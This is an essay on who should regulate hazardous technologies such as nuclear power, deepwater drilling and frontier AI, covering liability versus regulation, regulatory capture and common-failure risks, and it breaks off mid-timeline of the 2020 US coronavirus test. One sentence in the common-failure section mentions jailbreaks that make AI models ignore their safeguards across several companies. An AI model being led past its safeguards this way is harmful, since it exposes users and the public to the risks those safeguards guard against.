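# Who should regulate dangerous technologies, and who checks the regulators

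## Dangerous technologies and the reasons for regulating them

A high-hazard technology is one whose accidents are rare but can harm many people who had no say in the risk. Nuclear power is the standard example, since a reactor can run for decades without hurting anyone, but a serious accident can force nearby towns to evacuate. Aviation, offshore oil drilling, chemical plants, laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and medicines also fit this description to different degrees. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, is the newest and most disputed candidate. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) points to the disagreement among the three computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are sure that AI threatens humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun is just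 as sure that such fears are ridiculous.

Patients and airline passengers have some say, since they choose to swallow the pill or board the plane, but they cannot judge the risk. In *Liability for Accidents*, the economist Steven Shavell (2008) explains that if customers knew exactly how dangerous a product was, they would pay less for a dangerous one, and sellers would have enough reason to make it safe. Customers who don't know the risk can't do this, and people living downwind of a chemical plant are not its customers. In both cases, something other than the market has to give the company a reason to take care.

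### Making companies pay, or telling them what to do

There are two main ways to give a company a reason to take precautions. Under liability, people the company has harmed can sue, and a court can make it compensate them. Under safety regulation, an authority tells the company beforehand what precautions to take. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) compares the two on four points: whether the company or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

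The greatest weakness of liability for high-hazard technologies is that a company may have too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, called parties "judgment proof" when they cannot pay in full what a court finds they owe. The threat of lawsuits deters such companies too little.

Suppose a company has $1 billion in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that does $100 billion of harm. A precaution costing $10 million a year would halve that chance. It would cut the expected harm (probability times size) from $100 million a year to $50 million, so society would gain from it. But the company can lose only the $1 billion it has. The precaution would cut its own expected loss by just $0.5 million a year, from $1 million to $0.5 million, so the company would not spend $10 million on it.

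| Cost of care plus expected loss, per year | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Society | $100 million | $60 million |
| The company | $1 million | $10.5 million |

A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), gives the general formula. The best level of spending on care, x, minimises x + p(x)h, where p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending and h is the harm. The company instead minimises x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), where y is its assets and q is the probability that anyone sues. The company spends too little on care whenever y is below h or q is below 1.

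The company would still take some precautions. With $1 billion in assets, it would pay for this one if the price were $400,000, and it would pay the full $10 million once its assets reached $20 billion, a fifth of the possible harm. At $1 billion, though, even a stricter court would not lead it to spend the $10 million. Under the negligence rule, the most common form of liability, a company pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Even if this company knew a court would find it negligent after every accident, it would still save $9 million a year by skipping the precaution.

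The company also has too little reason to stay out of the business. Suppose it earns $30 million a year and the activity has no other benefit. Society then loses $70 million a year if the company operates without the precaution, or $30 million if it takes the precaution, while its owners make a healthy profit.

Managers also have personal reasons to avoid an accident that the formula leaves out, since they could lose their jobs, reputations and perhaps their liberty. To change this company's decision, however, those fears would have to matter as much as another $19 billion of losses. Shavell lists other responses to the problem besides safety regulation, including criminal liability and making a party with some control over the company pay in its place. Another is to require minimum assets or insurance, though Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*,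 warns that such requirements can also exclude small operators whose work is worthwhile.

The chance of escaping a lawsuit widens the gap. Harm can be hard to trace to its source, or so widely spread that nobody sues over it, and Shavell highlights health and environmental risks as examples. One case is a cancer that appears twenty years after a chemical leak, and another might be an outbreak whose origin nobody can prove. If only one injurer in four ever has to pay, courts can in principle correct for this by charging that one four times the harm. But this doesn't work if the company can't pay for the harm even once.

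Liability's advantage is that it leaves the decision to the company, which usually knows its own plant better than an official does. A regulator who cannot tell companies apart has to set one standard for all of them, and in Shavell's model the best available standard is the one that suits the average risk. Suppose ten companies look alike on paper, but one could cause $100 billion of harm and the other nine $1 billion each, with the same odds and the same precaution as before. Across all ten, the precaution would prevent $54.5 million of expected harm a year and cost $100 million. A sensible regulator would therefore not require it, and the dangerous company would carry on without it. The regulator would have made an error of laxity, which means allowing something it should have stopped.

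If five of the ten companies are dangerous, the comparison reverses, because requiring the precaution of all ten would prevent $252.5 million of harm and cost $100 million. The regulator therefore requires it of everyone, and the five safer companies each spend $10 million to prevent half a million dollars of harm. This is a mild form of excess caution. In its full form, the regulator stops or delays something it should have allowed. Ignorance alone can cause either mistake, even if the regulator is neither lazy nor corrupt.

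Frontier AI is harder for regulators to examine than a car or a medical device, which they can buy, take apart and test. Hadfield observes that the most advanced models are held inside companies, protected by trade secrets and confidentiality agreements, and that governments know little about them beyond what the companies have chosen to disclose. The companies' greater knowledge would be an argument for liability, except that nobody, including the developers, has a scientific understanding of how or why the models work. Hadfield would therefore begin with a confidential national register, on the view that the state has to learn what exists before it can write good rules about it. Developers would disclose to the register what they have built, how they tested it and what they know of its risks.

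Liability also seems cheaper to run, because lawsuits cost money only when harm happens, whereas inspectors draw salaries every year. But lawsuits are expensive when they do come. Shavell cites estimates that they use up a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. In the example, the company's precaution is worth $40 million a year after its own cost, so an office that spent $5 million a year enforcing it would still leave society $35 million ahead.

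From these four points, Shavell concluded that ordinary accidents should be left mainly to the courts, but that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation. In Shavell's model, the regulator can set a lower standard when companies are also liable for harm, since the more dangerous companies will do more than the minimum for fear of lawsuits. That advantage disappears when companies' assets fall below some level, because no company then does more than the standard requires.

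Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, justify regulation with the opposite concern, that liability deters too much. Because courts make mistakes that companies cannot predict, some companies stay out of useful new businesses. Safety standards can encourage them to enter if complying reduces or cancels their liability, which helps explain why a company might welcome a regulator. But if compliance cancels liability and the standard is wrong, victims cannot get compensation in court.

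### Limited liability and the release of AI systems

Economists have applied the argument to AI. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer that can release a system to everyone at once or first try it on a limited group. The system may harm people whether or not they use it, and the harm grows with the number of users. A trial gives some information about how severe the harm will be. The developer cares about its sales and its own small share of the harm, and it is more optimistic than the rest of society.

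One policy is to charge the developer for whatever damage the technology turns out to cause. A developer that shares society's view of the risk will then run the right trial and make the right decision about release. But a more optimistic developer expects to be charged little, so it releases the technology too readily.

Limited liability makes the policy fail even without the optimism. If the charge cannot exceed the developer's sales revenue for the period, charging for actual damage gives the wrong result in both the trial and the full release. Charging in advance for expected damage gives the right result in the full release, but the developer still runs the trial on too many people. Regulation still works under the cap if the regulator sets the size of the trial and then uses the results to decide whether to permit the release, because an order to withdraw a product binds a company regardless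 of its wealth.

This model, however, assumes a regulator that shares society's beliefs about the risk, interprets the trial correctly and seeks only to maximize total welfare. Shavell's regulator has less information but is equally well-intentioned. Neither model accounts for a regulator's interest in protecting its budget or an official's interest in a future job. In their conclusion, Guerreiro and colleagues name regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, as a significant danger, but they do not include it in their mathematics.

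### What regulators do, and who can be one

A regulator has four jobs. It writes rules about the precautions companies must take. It decides in advance whether a reactor may start up, a drug may go on sale or an aircraft design may fly. It inspects sites to check whether companies follow the rules, and it punishes those that don't with fines, suspended licences or closure.

The jobs depend on one another, as the example company shows. The company can afford a $15 million fine for skipping the $10 million precaution, and that fine is enough to deter it if inspectors are certain to notice. If they notice one year in ten, the fine has to be around $100 million. If nobody notices until the accident, the company can pay no more than its $1 billion, the same limit that applies to damages. Regulation can avoid this judgment-proof problem by punishing the missing precaution while the company is still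 solvent, but it works only as well as the inspection does. Pommey (2026) also shows that, contrary to standard theory, how a regulator divides penalties among the people responsible within a firm matters when some of them cannot pay.

Government need not do all four jobs. In government regulation, a public agency does them with its own staff. In private regulation, companies form an industry body that sets and enforces rules for its members, or they pay an outside organisation, called a third-party auditor, to check them against a standard. In mixed regulation, government keeps the legal power but private parties do part of the work. In one version, delegated authority, a private body or a company's own employees exercise public powers under an agency's supervision. In another, government licenses private organisations to regulate companies, and these licensed private regulators compete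 for the companies' business.

### Comparing real institutions

All of these arrangements rely on people, and there is no good reason to think that regulators differ in kind from the people they regulate. Executives respond to profit and competition, officials respond to careers, budgets and politics, and both fear blame. Most engineers and inspectors would hate to see anyone hurt, but the assumption here is that years of pressure influence decisions in both companies and regulatory agencies.

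Kenneth Arrow argued that free enterprise invests too little in invention, and concluded that government, or some other body outside the profit system, should pay for research. The economist Harold Demsetz replied in 1969 with a general warning that nobody can tell whether government would do better "solely by examining the free enterprise solution". *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), published by the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank that favours free markets, likens Arrow to a skating judge who gives the prize to the second contestant after watching only the first.

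Demsetz used the term "nirvana approach" for the mistake of comparing a flawed real institution with an ideal one instead of with other real ones. He thought it led people into three fallacies, each of which has a version in safety. Someone who infers from an oil spill that a government agency would have prevented it commits the "grass is always greener" fallacy. The "free lunch" fallacy is to call every remaining risk a failure without considering what removing it would require; Demsetz pointed out that nobody calls mining inefficient because some iron ore stays in the ground. The "people could be different" fallacy is to assume that the imagined agency's officials would lack the failings of everyone else. Demsetz noted that government employees dislike risk too, and that politicians particularly dislike the risk of losing office. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana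 Viewpoint* (2021) adds that any new policy has to pass through legislators and then regulators, both of whom are self-interested.

By this standard, Guerreiro and colleagues have usefully shown what an ideal regulator could achieve with AI, but not what a real one would do.

The warning applies equally to regulators' failures. If an agency misses a defect or delays a good medicine for years, that does not prove that the industry alone or a private inspector would have done better. Demsetz himself may have made this kind of mistake. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, argues that Demsetz's 1967 article on property rights claimed to compare several institutions but examined only one, and that it "exemplifies perfectly" the nirvana approach.

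### Private harm and state harm on one scale

Comparing real institutions requires a common measure of their faults, and Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues (2003) propose one in *The new comparative economics*. They use "disorder" for harm by private parties, including theft, broken agreements, monopoly pricing and accidents that injure other people. They use "dictatorship" for harm by the state and its agents, from murder and the seizure of property to regulators helping established firms keep competitors out. A state with more power to control private harm also has more power that it can abuse.

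They rank four ways of controlling business by how much power each gives the state. For a nuclear plant, these would be, from least to most state power, relying on the operator's wish to keep its good name, letting the neighbours sue, having an agency write rules and inspect, and having the state own and run the plant. Their graph shows losses from the state on one axis and losses from private parties on the other, in the same units. A curve marks the best combinations a society can achieve, and the right choice is the point on it where the two losses add up to the least. They assume that each further step in state power prevents less private harm than the step before, but concede that this can fail. Price controls, for example, can increase both kinds of harm at once, through political favouritism on one side and bribery on the other.

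The scheme considers each rule as it is actually enforced, including evasion and bribes, so a strict rule that nobody enforces gets no credit. The curve's position depends on a society's "civic capital", roughly its members' ability to cooperate. The paper argues that Sweden could try laissez-faire or socialism and get decent results either way, while in Albania property would be insecure even under the best available balance. A good safety record under one form of regulation in one country is therefore weak evidence that the same form would work elsewhere.

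The framework's main weakness is that it measures different harms in a common unit. Nobody has a reliable way to compare the harm from a reactor accident with the harm from a medicine that arrives three years late, let alone to compare either with an official's abuse of power. Ranking institutions by state power alone is also awkward for mixed regulation, although the framework includes intermediate cases, such as public rules that private citizens enforce by suing.

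For the company with $1 billion in assets, moving from lawsuits to regulation is worth $40 million a year if the regulator actually secures the precaution. The costs of regulation are the agency's salaries, its delays, its mistaken orders and any favours it does for established firms. If these total less than $40 million a year, the agency is worth having. Otherwise, society does better to live with the risk, unless a private or mixed regulator can secure the same precaution at a lower cost.

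## What pulls regulators away from public safety

An agency can fail to get the company to take the $10 million precaution for several reasons. Its inspectors may not understand the plant, or there may be too few of them to visit it. They may have studied the precaution and honestly concluded that it isn't worth the money. Or the company may have deliberately influenced them to stop asking for it. People call all of these regulatory capture, but the term properly covers only the last.

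### What counts as capture

George Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and run mainly for the industry's benefit. The article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. One of Stigler's examples was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers $5 billion or more a year. Stigler reckoned that the industry would have been just as satisfied with $2.5 billion in cash, but refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with any new entrants.

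Stigler's statistical evidence came from the weight limits that states put on trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to set lower limits where railways ran mostly short hauls and so were most exposed to competition from trucks. Limits were higher where farmers owned many trucks. But states with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, which is what an official thinking only of the public would do. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article, with the famous "as a rule" line as the main example.

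Stigler was mostly worried about regulators who keep competitors out of an industry. People who live near a chemical plant have nearly the opposite worry, that the industry will get safety rules weakened or left unenforced. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this corrosive capture. They suspect that companies find it easier to unite behind lower costs for all of them than behind barriers that help some and hurt others.

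Carpenter and Moss also set a much stricter standard of proof. They define capture as an industry deliberately and repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging capture must therefore say what policy would have served the public, specifically enough that a critic could prove the claim wrong. The accuser must also show that actual policy shifted away from that policy in the industry's favour, and that the industry's efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

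Showing that an industry had a motive to influence its regulator doesn't meet this standard, and neither does showing that it benefited, since an industry can gain from a regulator's mistake or from a rule that serves everyone. Carpenter and Moss cite a letter that Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and soon afterwards US attorney general, wrote to a railway president in 1892. Olney advised against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the older the railway commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the commission was captured, but it shows only that one interested observer expected this to happen.

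Hardly any case meets Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls "exceptionally demanding". Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had admitted no new trunk airlines between 1938 and Stigler's article, probably comes closest, but even there they find proof of the industry's role elusive. They accept that their definition will miss some real capture because they think false accusations are now the more common error. That is a reasonable rule for scholars. But companies seldom record why they took an official to dinner, so residents deciding whether to trust a plant's inspectors shouldn't take a lack of proof as evidence that the inspectors are independent.

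Capture also comes in degrees. It is weak if the public still gains from the regulation, and strong if the public would do better with no regulation or with a completely new system. Society gains $35 million a year from regulating the example company, so capture is weak if industry influence wastes $10 million of that a year and strong if it wastes $40 million. In their conclusion to the same volume, Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulatory systems are weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. Even strong capture is not always a reason to deregulate, because if the industry's aim was to have no effective safety rules, abolishing the agency would achieve it.

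Several signs can help an outsider tell why a precaution is missing. Ignorant inspectors should make mistakes in both directions, sometimes ordering useless precautions. Overstretched inspectors should do well at the plants they manage to visit. Inspectors who honestly agree with the company should be able to give reasons that convince experts with no stake in the matter. Capture is the likelier explanation when officials knew of a danger, proposed to act, and gave way after the industry objected without offering new evidence.

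These explanations can overlap, because an industry may lobby the legislature to underfund its regulator. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, list underfunded agencies among the possible results of capture. Contact between a regulator and an industry is, by itself, weak evidence of capture. Reiss (2014) objects that the word "capture" stigmatizes any close relationship between the two and so hides what regulators gain from cooperation.

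### How the pull works

The economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with a lot at stake usually organizes better than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a million people live near the example company's plant. The precaution would reduce their expected losses by $50 million a year, or $50 each, and it would cost the company $10 million. The company will send lawyers to every hearing, but few neighbours will give up an afternoon for $50. The people a future accident would hurt also don't know in advance who they are.

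Much of this pressure goes through politicians. A company can contribute to the campaigns of legislators who control the agency's budget, and its workers and suppliers vote. But politicians and their voters may simply want cheap energy or local jobs. An agency that goes easy on an industry for that reason is responding to political pressure, but it hasn't necessarily been captured. Pressure can also come from other organized interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies whose livelihoods AI threatens could try to sway a central AI regulator. Fear of being blamed for visible harm pushes officials towards excess caution.

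Regulators also depend on companies for information. A company can mislead an official without lying, by describing the tests that went well and taking months to answer questions about the others. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a cryptocurrency exchange sent former government cybercrime specialists to a hearing. They helped Congress but also made points that suited the company, and it is hard for someone who knows less than the witness to tell the two apart.

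An official may also come to see the world as the industry does, possibly without noticing. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture, and argues that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they regard as their own kind, meet socially or look up to. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a mistaken belief that engineers in government and industry picked up at the same universities counts as capture only if companies worked to spread it. The pull toward the industry's view is presumably stronger when the people checking a product work for its maker, as at Boeing.

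### The price of an official's silence

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1988; journal version 1991) models an official's temptation to hide evidence that would hurt a firm. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high. The agency sometimes finds out, and Congress relies on the agency's report. The agency cannot forge evidence, but it can hide what it found and report that it learned nothing. This benefits a low-cost firm, because Congress pays the firm more than it needs when it doesn't know the firm's true costs.

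The firm can therefore offer something in return, but favours are worth less to the official than the firm spends on them. The official may value a gift at less than its price, a secret payment risks prosecution, and an official with a conscience will get less satisfaction from either. Let S be the amount an honest report would cost the firm, and suppose the firm must spend 1 + λ dollars to give the official one dollar's worth of benefit. The official reports honestly if the reward for doing so, R, is at least S / (1 + λ).

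The same reasoning applies to safety inspections. When inspections are rare, an inspector who notices the missing precaution can cost the example company a $100 million fine. Suppose each dollar the company spends on favours is worth 20 cents to the inspector, so that 1 + λ is 5. The company can then spend up to $100 million, the amount of the fine, on favours worth $20 million to the inspector. Only a reward above $20 million is sure to keep the inspector honest, and no government pays inspectors that much.

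The formula also implies some cheaper designs. If inspectors were certain to notice a violation, the fine could fall to $15 million, and the reward would only have to exceed $3 million. Restrictions on gifts and later jobs lower λ. If they cut the value of a favour to 5 cents on the dollar, the reward for reporting the $100 million violation would fall to $5 million. Several officials could also be given the same evidence, although this goes beyond the original model. A company that has to satisfy ten of them separately can offer each only $2 million.

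| Arrangement | Company's loss from an honest report | Value of a $1 favour to an official | Reward needed per official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare inspections, one official | $100 million | 20 cents | $20 million |
| Certain detection, one official | $15 million | 20 cents | $3 million |
| Tighter limits on favours | $100 million | 5 cents | $5 million |
| Ten officials with the evidence | $100 million | 20 cents | $2 million |

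Laffont and Tirole most emphasize reducing what the firm has at stake. In their model, Congress gives a firm that may have high costs a weaker incentive to reduce them. This makes it less profitable for a low-cost firm to pretend its costs are high, but prices end up higher. The same reasoning poses a problem for safety regulators, because a heavier fine also makes an inspector's silence more valuable to the firm.

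Nobody pays a bribe in the model's solution, because Congress sets the reward high enough to prevent it. The public still loses because of the cost of the reward and the weaker incentives. A lack of bribery scandals is therefore poor evidence that the threat of capture does no harm.

In the model, rival lobbies can also add to each other's influence instead of cancelling it out. Suppose local environmentalists want the firm to produce less. When Congress doesn't know the firm's costs, a high-cost firm produces less, so the environmentalists also gain if the agency hides what it knows about such a firm. Stronger environmentalists then raise the low-cost firm's profit. This result assumes that the firm is too important to close. Consumers gain no influence in the model because they would benefit from the truth and so have no reason to pay the agency to stay silent.

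The model deals with a monopolist's costs, not accidents. It assumes a Congress that wants only what is best for society and an agency that can't threaten an innocent firm with invented findings, though a corrupt inspector might do so.

### Future jobs

Firms can favour a regulator with a job after government, which is often legal, can be very valuable, and need never be promised aloud. Laffont and Tirole quote a former US assistant secretary of defense, J. Ronald Fox, who warned that officers who were too firm with contractors might damage their chances of a second career. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) models firms that reward lenient officials with lucrative positions.

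In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and to other likely employers. The effect was strongest in years when those firms were recruiting. Later patents cited these patents less often, which suggests they were of lower quality.

Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues found mostly the opposite in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). They studied 336 trial lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 284 civil cases about misleading financial accounts. On the whole, lawyers who later joined private law firms had pursued their cases more aggressively, apparently because being tough in court was a way to show their skill. There were exceptions, including some evidence of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

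The difference may lie in what the next employer wants. A law firm can sell a former prosecutor's knowledge and reputation to clients who fear prosecution. A patent applicant benefits directly when an examiner grants the patent. An inspector whose most likely next employer is the company that runs the plant looks more like the examiner, but this is an inference, because neither study concerned safety. A complete ban on such moves, however, would discourage people who know the industry from working for the agency.

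### Regulators that also promote the industry

An agency that must promote an industry as well as regulate its safety has a reason to go easy on it, even if no company lobbies the agency. In 1954 Congress gave the US Atomic Energy Commission both duties for civilian nuclear power. By the early 1970s the commission was in a public fight over emergency cooling systems, after small-scale tests suggested that cooling water might not reach an overheating reactor core. Some experts from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted its safety criteria. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* records that by 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted the two duties separated. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission that year and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

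The mandate to promote nuclear power explains more here than capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the government wanted a nuclear industry before there was much of an industry to lobby for one. Congress later separated promotion from regulation, but the staff's habits changed more slowly than their legal duties. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission under John Kemeny found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the new regulator, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety.

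The Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's royalties and policed drilling safety. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The *Wall Street Journal* columnist Gerald O'Driscoll called it "a striking example of regulatory capture".

*Deep Water* (2011), the national commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon spill, describes how the industry resisted mandatory safety-management plans, which the Minerals Management Service left voluntary for nearly two decades. The Interior Department's inspector general found that inspectors in one of the agency's Louisiana offices had accepted hunting trips and sports tickets, and that one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company.

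But the agency was also weak. An Interior Department safety board counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, compared with 5 for 23 in the Pacific. The national commission found that the inspectors' training and expertise had not kept up with deepwater drilling. Hours before the blowout, the rig's crew misread a pressure test of the well, and no federal rule required that test or explained how to interpret it. Politicians also wanted the oil and the revenue. Carpenter and Moss include Christopher Carrigan's chapter on the agency among case studies suggesting that observers diagnose capture too often. Weakness seems to explain more of the immediate failure than capture does, though the industry's long resistance to stricter rules helped keep the agency weak.

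The strongest of the three cases for capture is Japan before the Fukushima accident of March 2011. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan's parliament appointed a commission, which interviewed more than a thousand people and reported in 2012 that the agency and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all the plant's electricity. The agency knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this but gave it no specific instructions. Regulators had earlier told power companies that they did not need to plan for a long blackout, and then asked the companies to write the justification.

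The parliamentary commission blamed collusion among government, regulators and TEPCO, and described power companies lobbying to soften or delay new rules. That is close to the evidence of intent and action that Carpenter and Moss require. The regulators also lacked expertise, which made them more dependent on the companies, and had publicly committed themselves to the claim that the plants were safe. The regulators' weakness contributed, but it cannot explain why they failed to correct a danger they knew about.

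All three regulators had a dual mandate, but this doesn't show how much harm such mandates do. These agencies are famous because something went wrong. A fair test would also include dual-mandate agencies with good records and single-purpose regulators that failed.

### Early evidence on AI

For AI, researchers have so far mostly studied the ways industry can influence policy. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mainly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who was then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed interviewees a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

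| Means of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Lobbying and other direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influencing academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Using the status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influencing the media | 7 |
| Political donations and gifts | 4 |

These counts record how often a concern came up, not how much policy changed as a result, and a printed list may have prompted some of the answers. Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, but most feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) instead shares Stigler's worry that large technology companies will shape new rules to entrench themselves,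 and prefers to rely on general law and the courts.

The interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, including preventing harm, innovation and community empowerment. This makes even the first step of Carpenter and Moss's test hard, because an accuser has to say which policy would have served the public. Someone who puts innovation first may welcome a weak rule that someone else would see as evidence of capture.

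In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) labelled 249 instances of 27 "capture mechanisms" in 100 news articles. They took 25 articles from a collection researchers had compiled on capture, and sampled the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the collection but only 3% of those from Reuters, so its apparent frequency depends heavily on the choice of articles. Across both sets, they found ten cases of people moving between government and industry, six of them in the United States.

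Labelling the articles also took a lot of judgment. The two people reading each article chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, and had none in common for 35, before they discussed their differences. The list of mechanisms includes breaking existing laws, hyping technology and complaining publicly of unfair rules, none of which shows that a regulator gave in to a company. Birhane and colleagues say that they do not measure how much capture occurs. Measuring that would require records of what officials intended before companies approached them and what they decided afterwards.

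## Whether a failed regulator can do more harm than a failed company

Regulator failure is harm that a regulator causes, or fails to prevent when it had the power and the duty to. The argument that it can be worse than anything one company does has five premises. First, a bad rule from the agency puts the people near every plant at risk, while an inspector who goes easy on the example company endangers only the people near its plant. Second, companies can't leave a bad regulator for a better one. Third, official approval makes companies, buyers and courts less watchful. Fourth, a failed agency doesn't go bankrupt, and its victims can rarely sue it. Fifth, governments can use an agency's powers for purposes unrelated to safety.

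### Ten designs or one

Suppose ten companies each design their own safety system, and each system has a 1% chance of failing in any year, independently of the others. On average, one system fails every ten years. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in a hundred billion billion. Now suppose a regulator makes all ten companies use one design, which also has a 1% chance of failing each year. If it fails, it fails at all ten companies. The average number of failures stays the same, but the chance that all ten fail in the same year rises to 1%. This is a common failure, a mistake that affects many companies at once because they follow the same rule or rely on the same approval.

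| Per year | Ten independent designs | One mandated design |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one company fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail together | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1% |

If ten failures at once do ten times the harm of one, the two arrangements do the same harm on average. The mandated design is worse if they do more than ten times the harm, which tends to happen when one company can normally fill in for another. A hospital whose usual laboratory has a faulty test can send its samples to another laboratory, unless they all use the same test. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of failures, so that one failure costs $1 billion and ten together cost $100 billion. The expected harm is then $109 million a year with independent designs and $1 billion with the mandated one.

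The comparison reverses if a single failure is a catastrophe for everyone. Imagine ten laboratories working on a pathogen that would cause a pandemic if it escaped from any of them. A second escape in the same year would add little harm, so the expected harm depends mainly on the chance of at least one. If the laboratories use independent designs, each with a 1% chance of failing, that chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, compared with 1% if they all share an equally reliable design. The regulator could even impose a design nine times as likely to fail as the laboratories' own and still make a pandemic slightly less likely.

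Many hazards fit both cases to some degree. A reactor accident mainly harms the surrounding region, so the harm from several accidents roughly adds up. But a design fault that forced a country to shut all its reactors at once could leave it short of electricity. A bad medicine harms the patients who take it, and a fault common to every version of the medicine is much worse if there is no substitute. People disagree about which case applies to frontier AI. Those who mainly fear that one system will escape human control should want to minimize the chance of a first failure, while those who mainly fear that hospitals, banks and power companies will all rely on models with the same weakness should worry more about common failure.

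The comparison so far assumes that the regulator makes nothing safer, which is unfair to it. In the example where harm grows with the square of the failures, a common design matches the expected harm of independent designs only if the regulator cuts its chance of failure from 1% to about 0.11%, which is a big improvement to ask for. A regulator can instead tell each company how safe its system must be and let the company work out how to achieve that. If this halves each company's chance of failure and the designs stay independent, the chance of at least one failure falls from 9.6% to 4.9%, and the chance that all ten fail together stays negligible. Some common risk remains, because the regulator may judge all ten designs with the same flawed test.

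The main objection to the first premise is that companies aren't independent even when nobody regulates them. They buy from the same suppliers, hire from the same universities and copy whatever works. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, gives the example of a jailbreak, a trick for getting an AI model to ignore its safeguards, which may work on similar models at several companies before any of them has had time to respond. Competition can have the same effect. If a month of safety testing would make a company lose its lead, each company has a reason to skip the testing once its rivals do, and all ten end up with the same gap.

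Suppose shared causes like these account for a fifth of each company's 1% risk. Then, even without a regulator, the chance that all ten fail together is 0.2%. The mandated design raises it fivefold, to 1%, which is bad but a much smaller increase than if joint failure had been nearly impossible before.

Mehta compares the AI industry with banking before the 2007–08 crisis, in which losses spread across the system. The comparison is awkward evidence about unregulated companies, because banks already had many regulators. Mehta proposes a government clearinghouse that would collect developers' reports of dangerous capabilities and security failures, and watch for risks building up across the industry. A central body can cause a failure across the industry, but it may also be the only one able to detect such a failure in advance.

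### The American coronavirus test

In February 2020 the United States had one authorized test for the new coronavirus, and very few of the laboratories that received it could use it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed and made the test, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided which tests laboratories could use on patients. The CDC's role was closer to that of a failed company, while the FDA was the regulator whose rules left the country depending on the CDC's test.

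Both agencies belong to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose inspector general reviewed their work. *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (HHS OIG, 2023) describes a research laboratory with two or three scientists and no procedures for manufacturing test kits. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time. Staff used roughly four conflicting versions of the quality-control procedures, and CDC shipped the kits before finishing its checks.

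HHS OIG's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022) covers the FDA's side. It gives the main dates, together with *FDA Took Steps to Help Make Tests Available* (2022) from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.

| 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 February | The FDA authorizes CDC's test, a day after receiving the complete application |
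| 6 February | CDC begins sending kits to public health laboratories |
| 10 February | CDC tells the FDA that ten laboratories have reported problems; two days later the number is 26 |
| 21 February | CDC tells the FDA that only seven public health laboratories are using the test |
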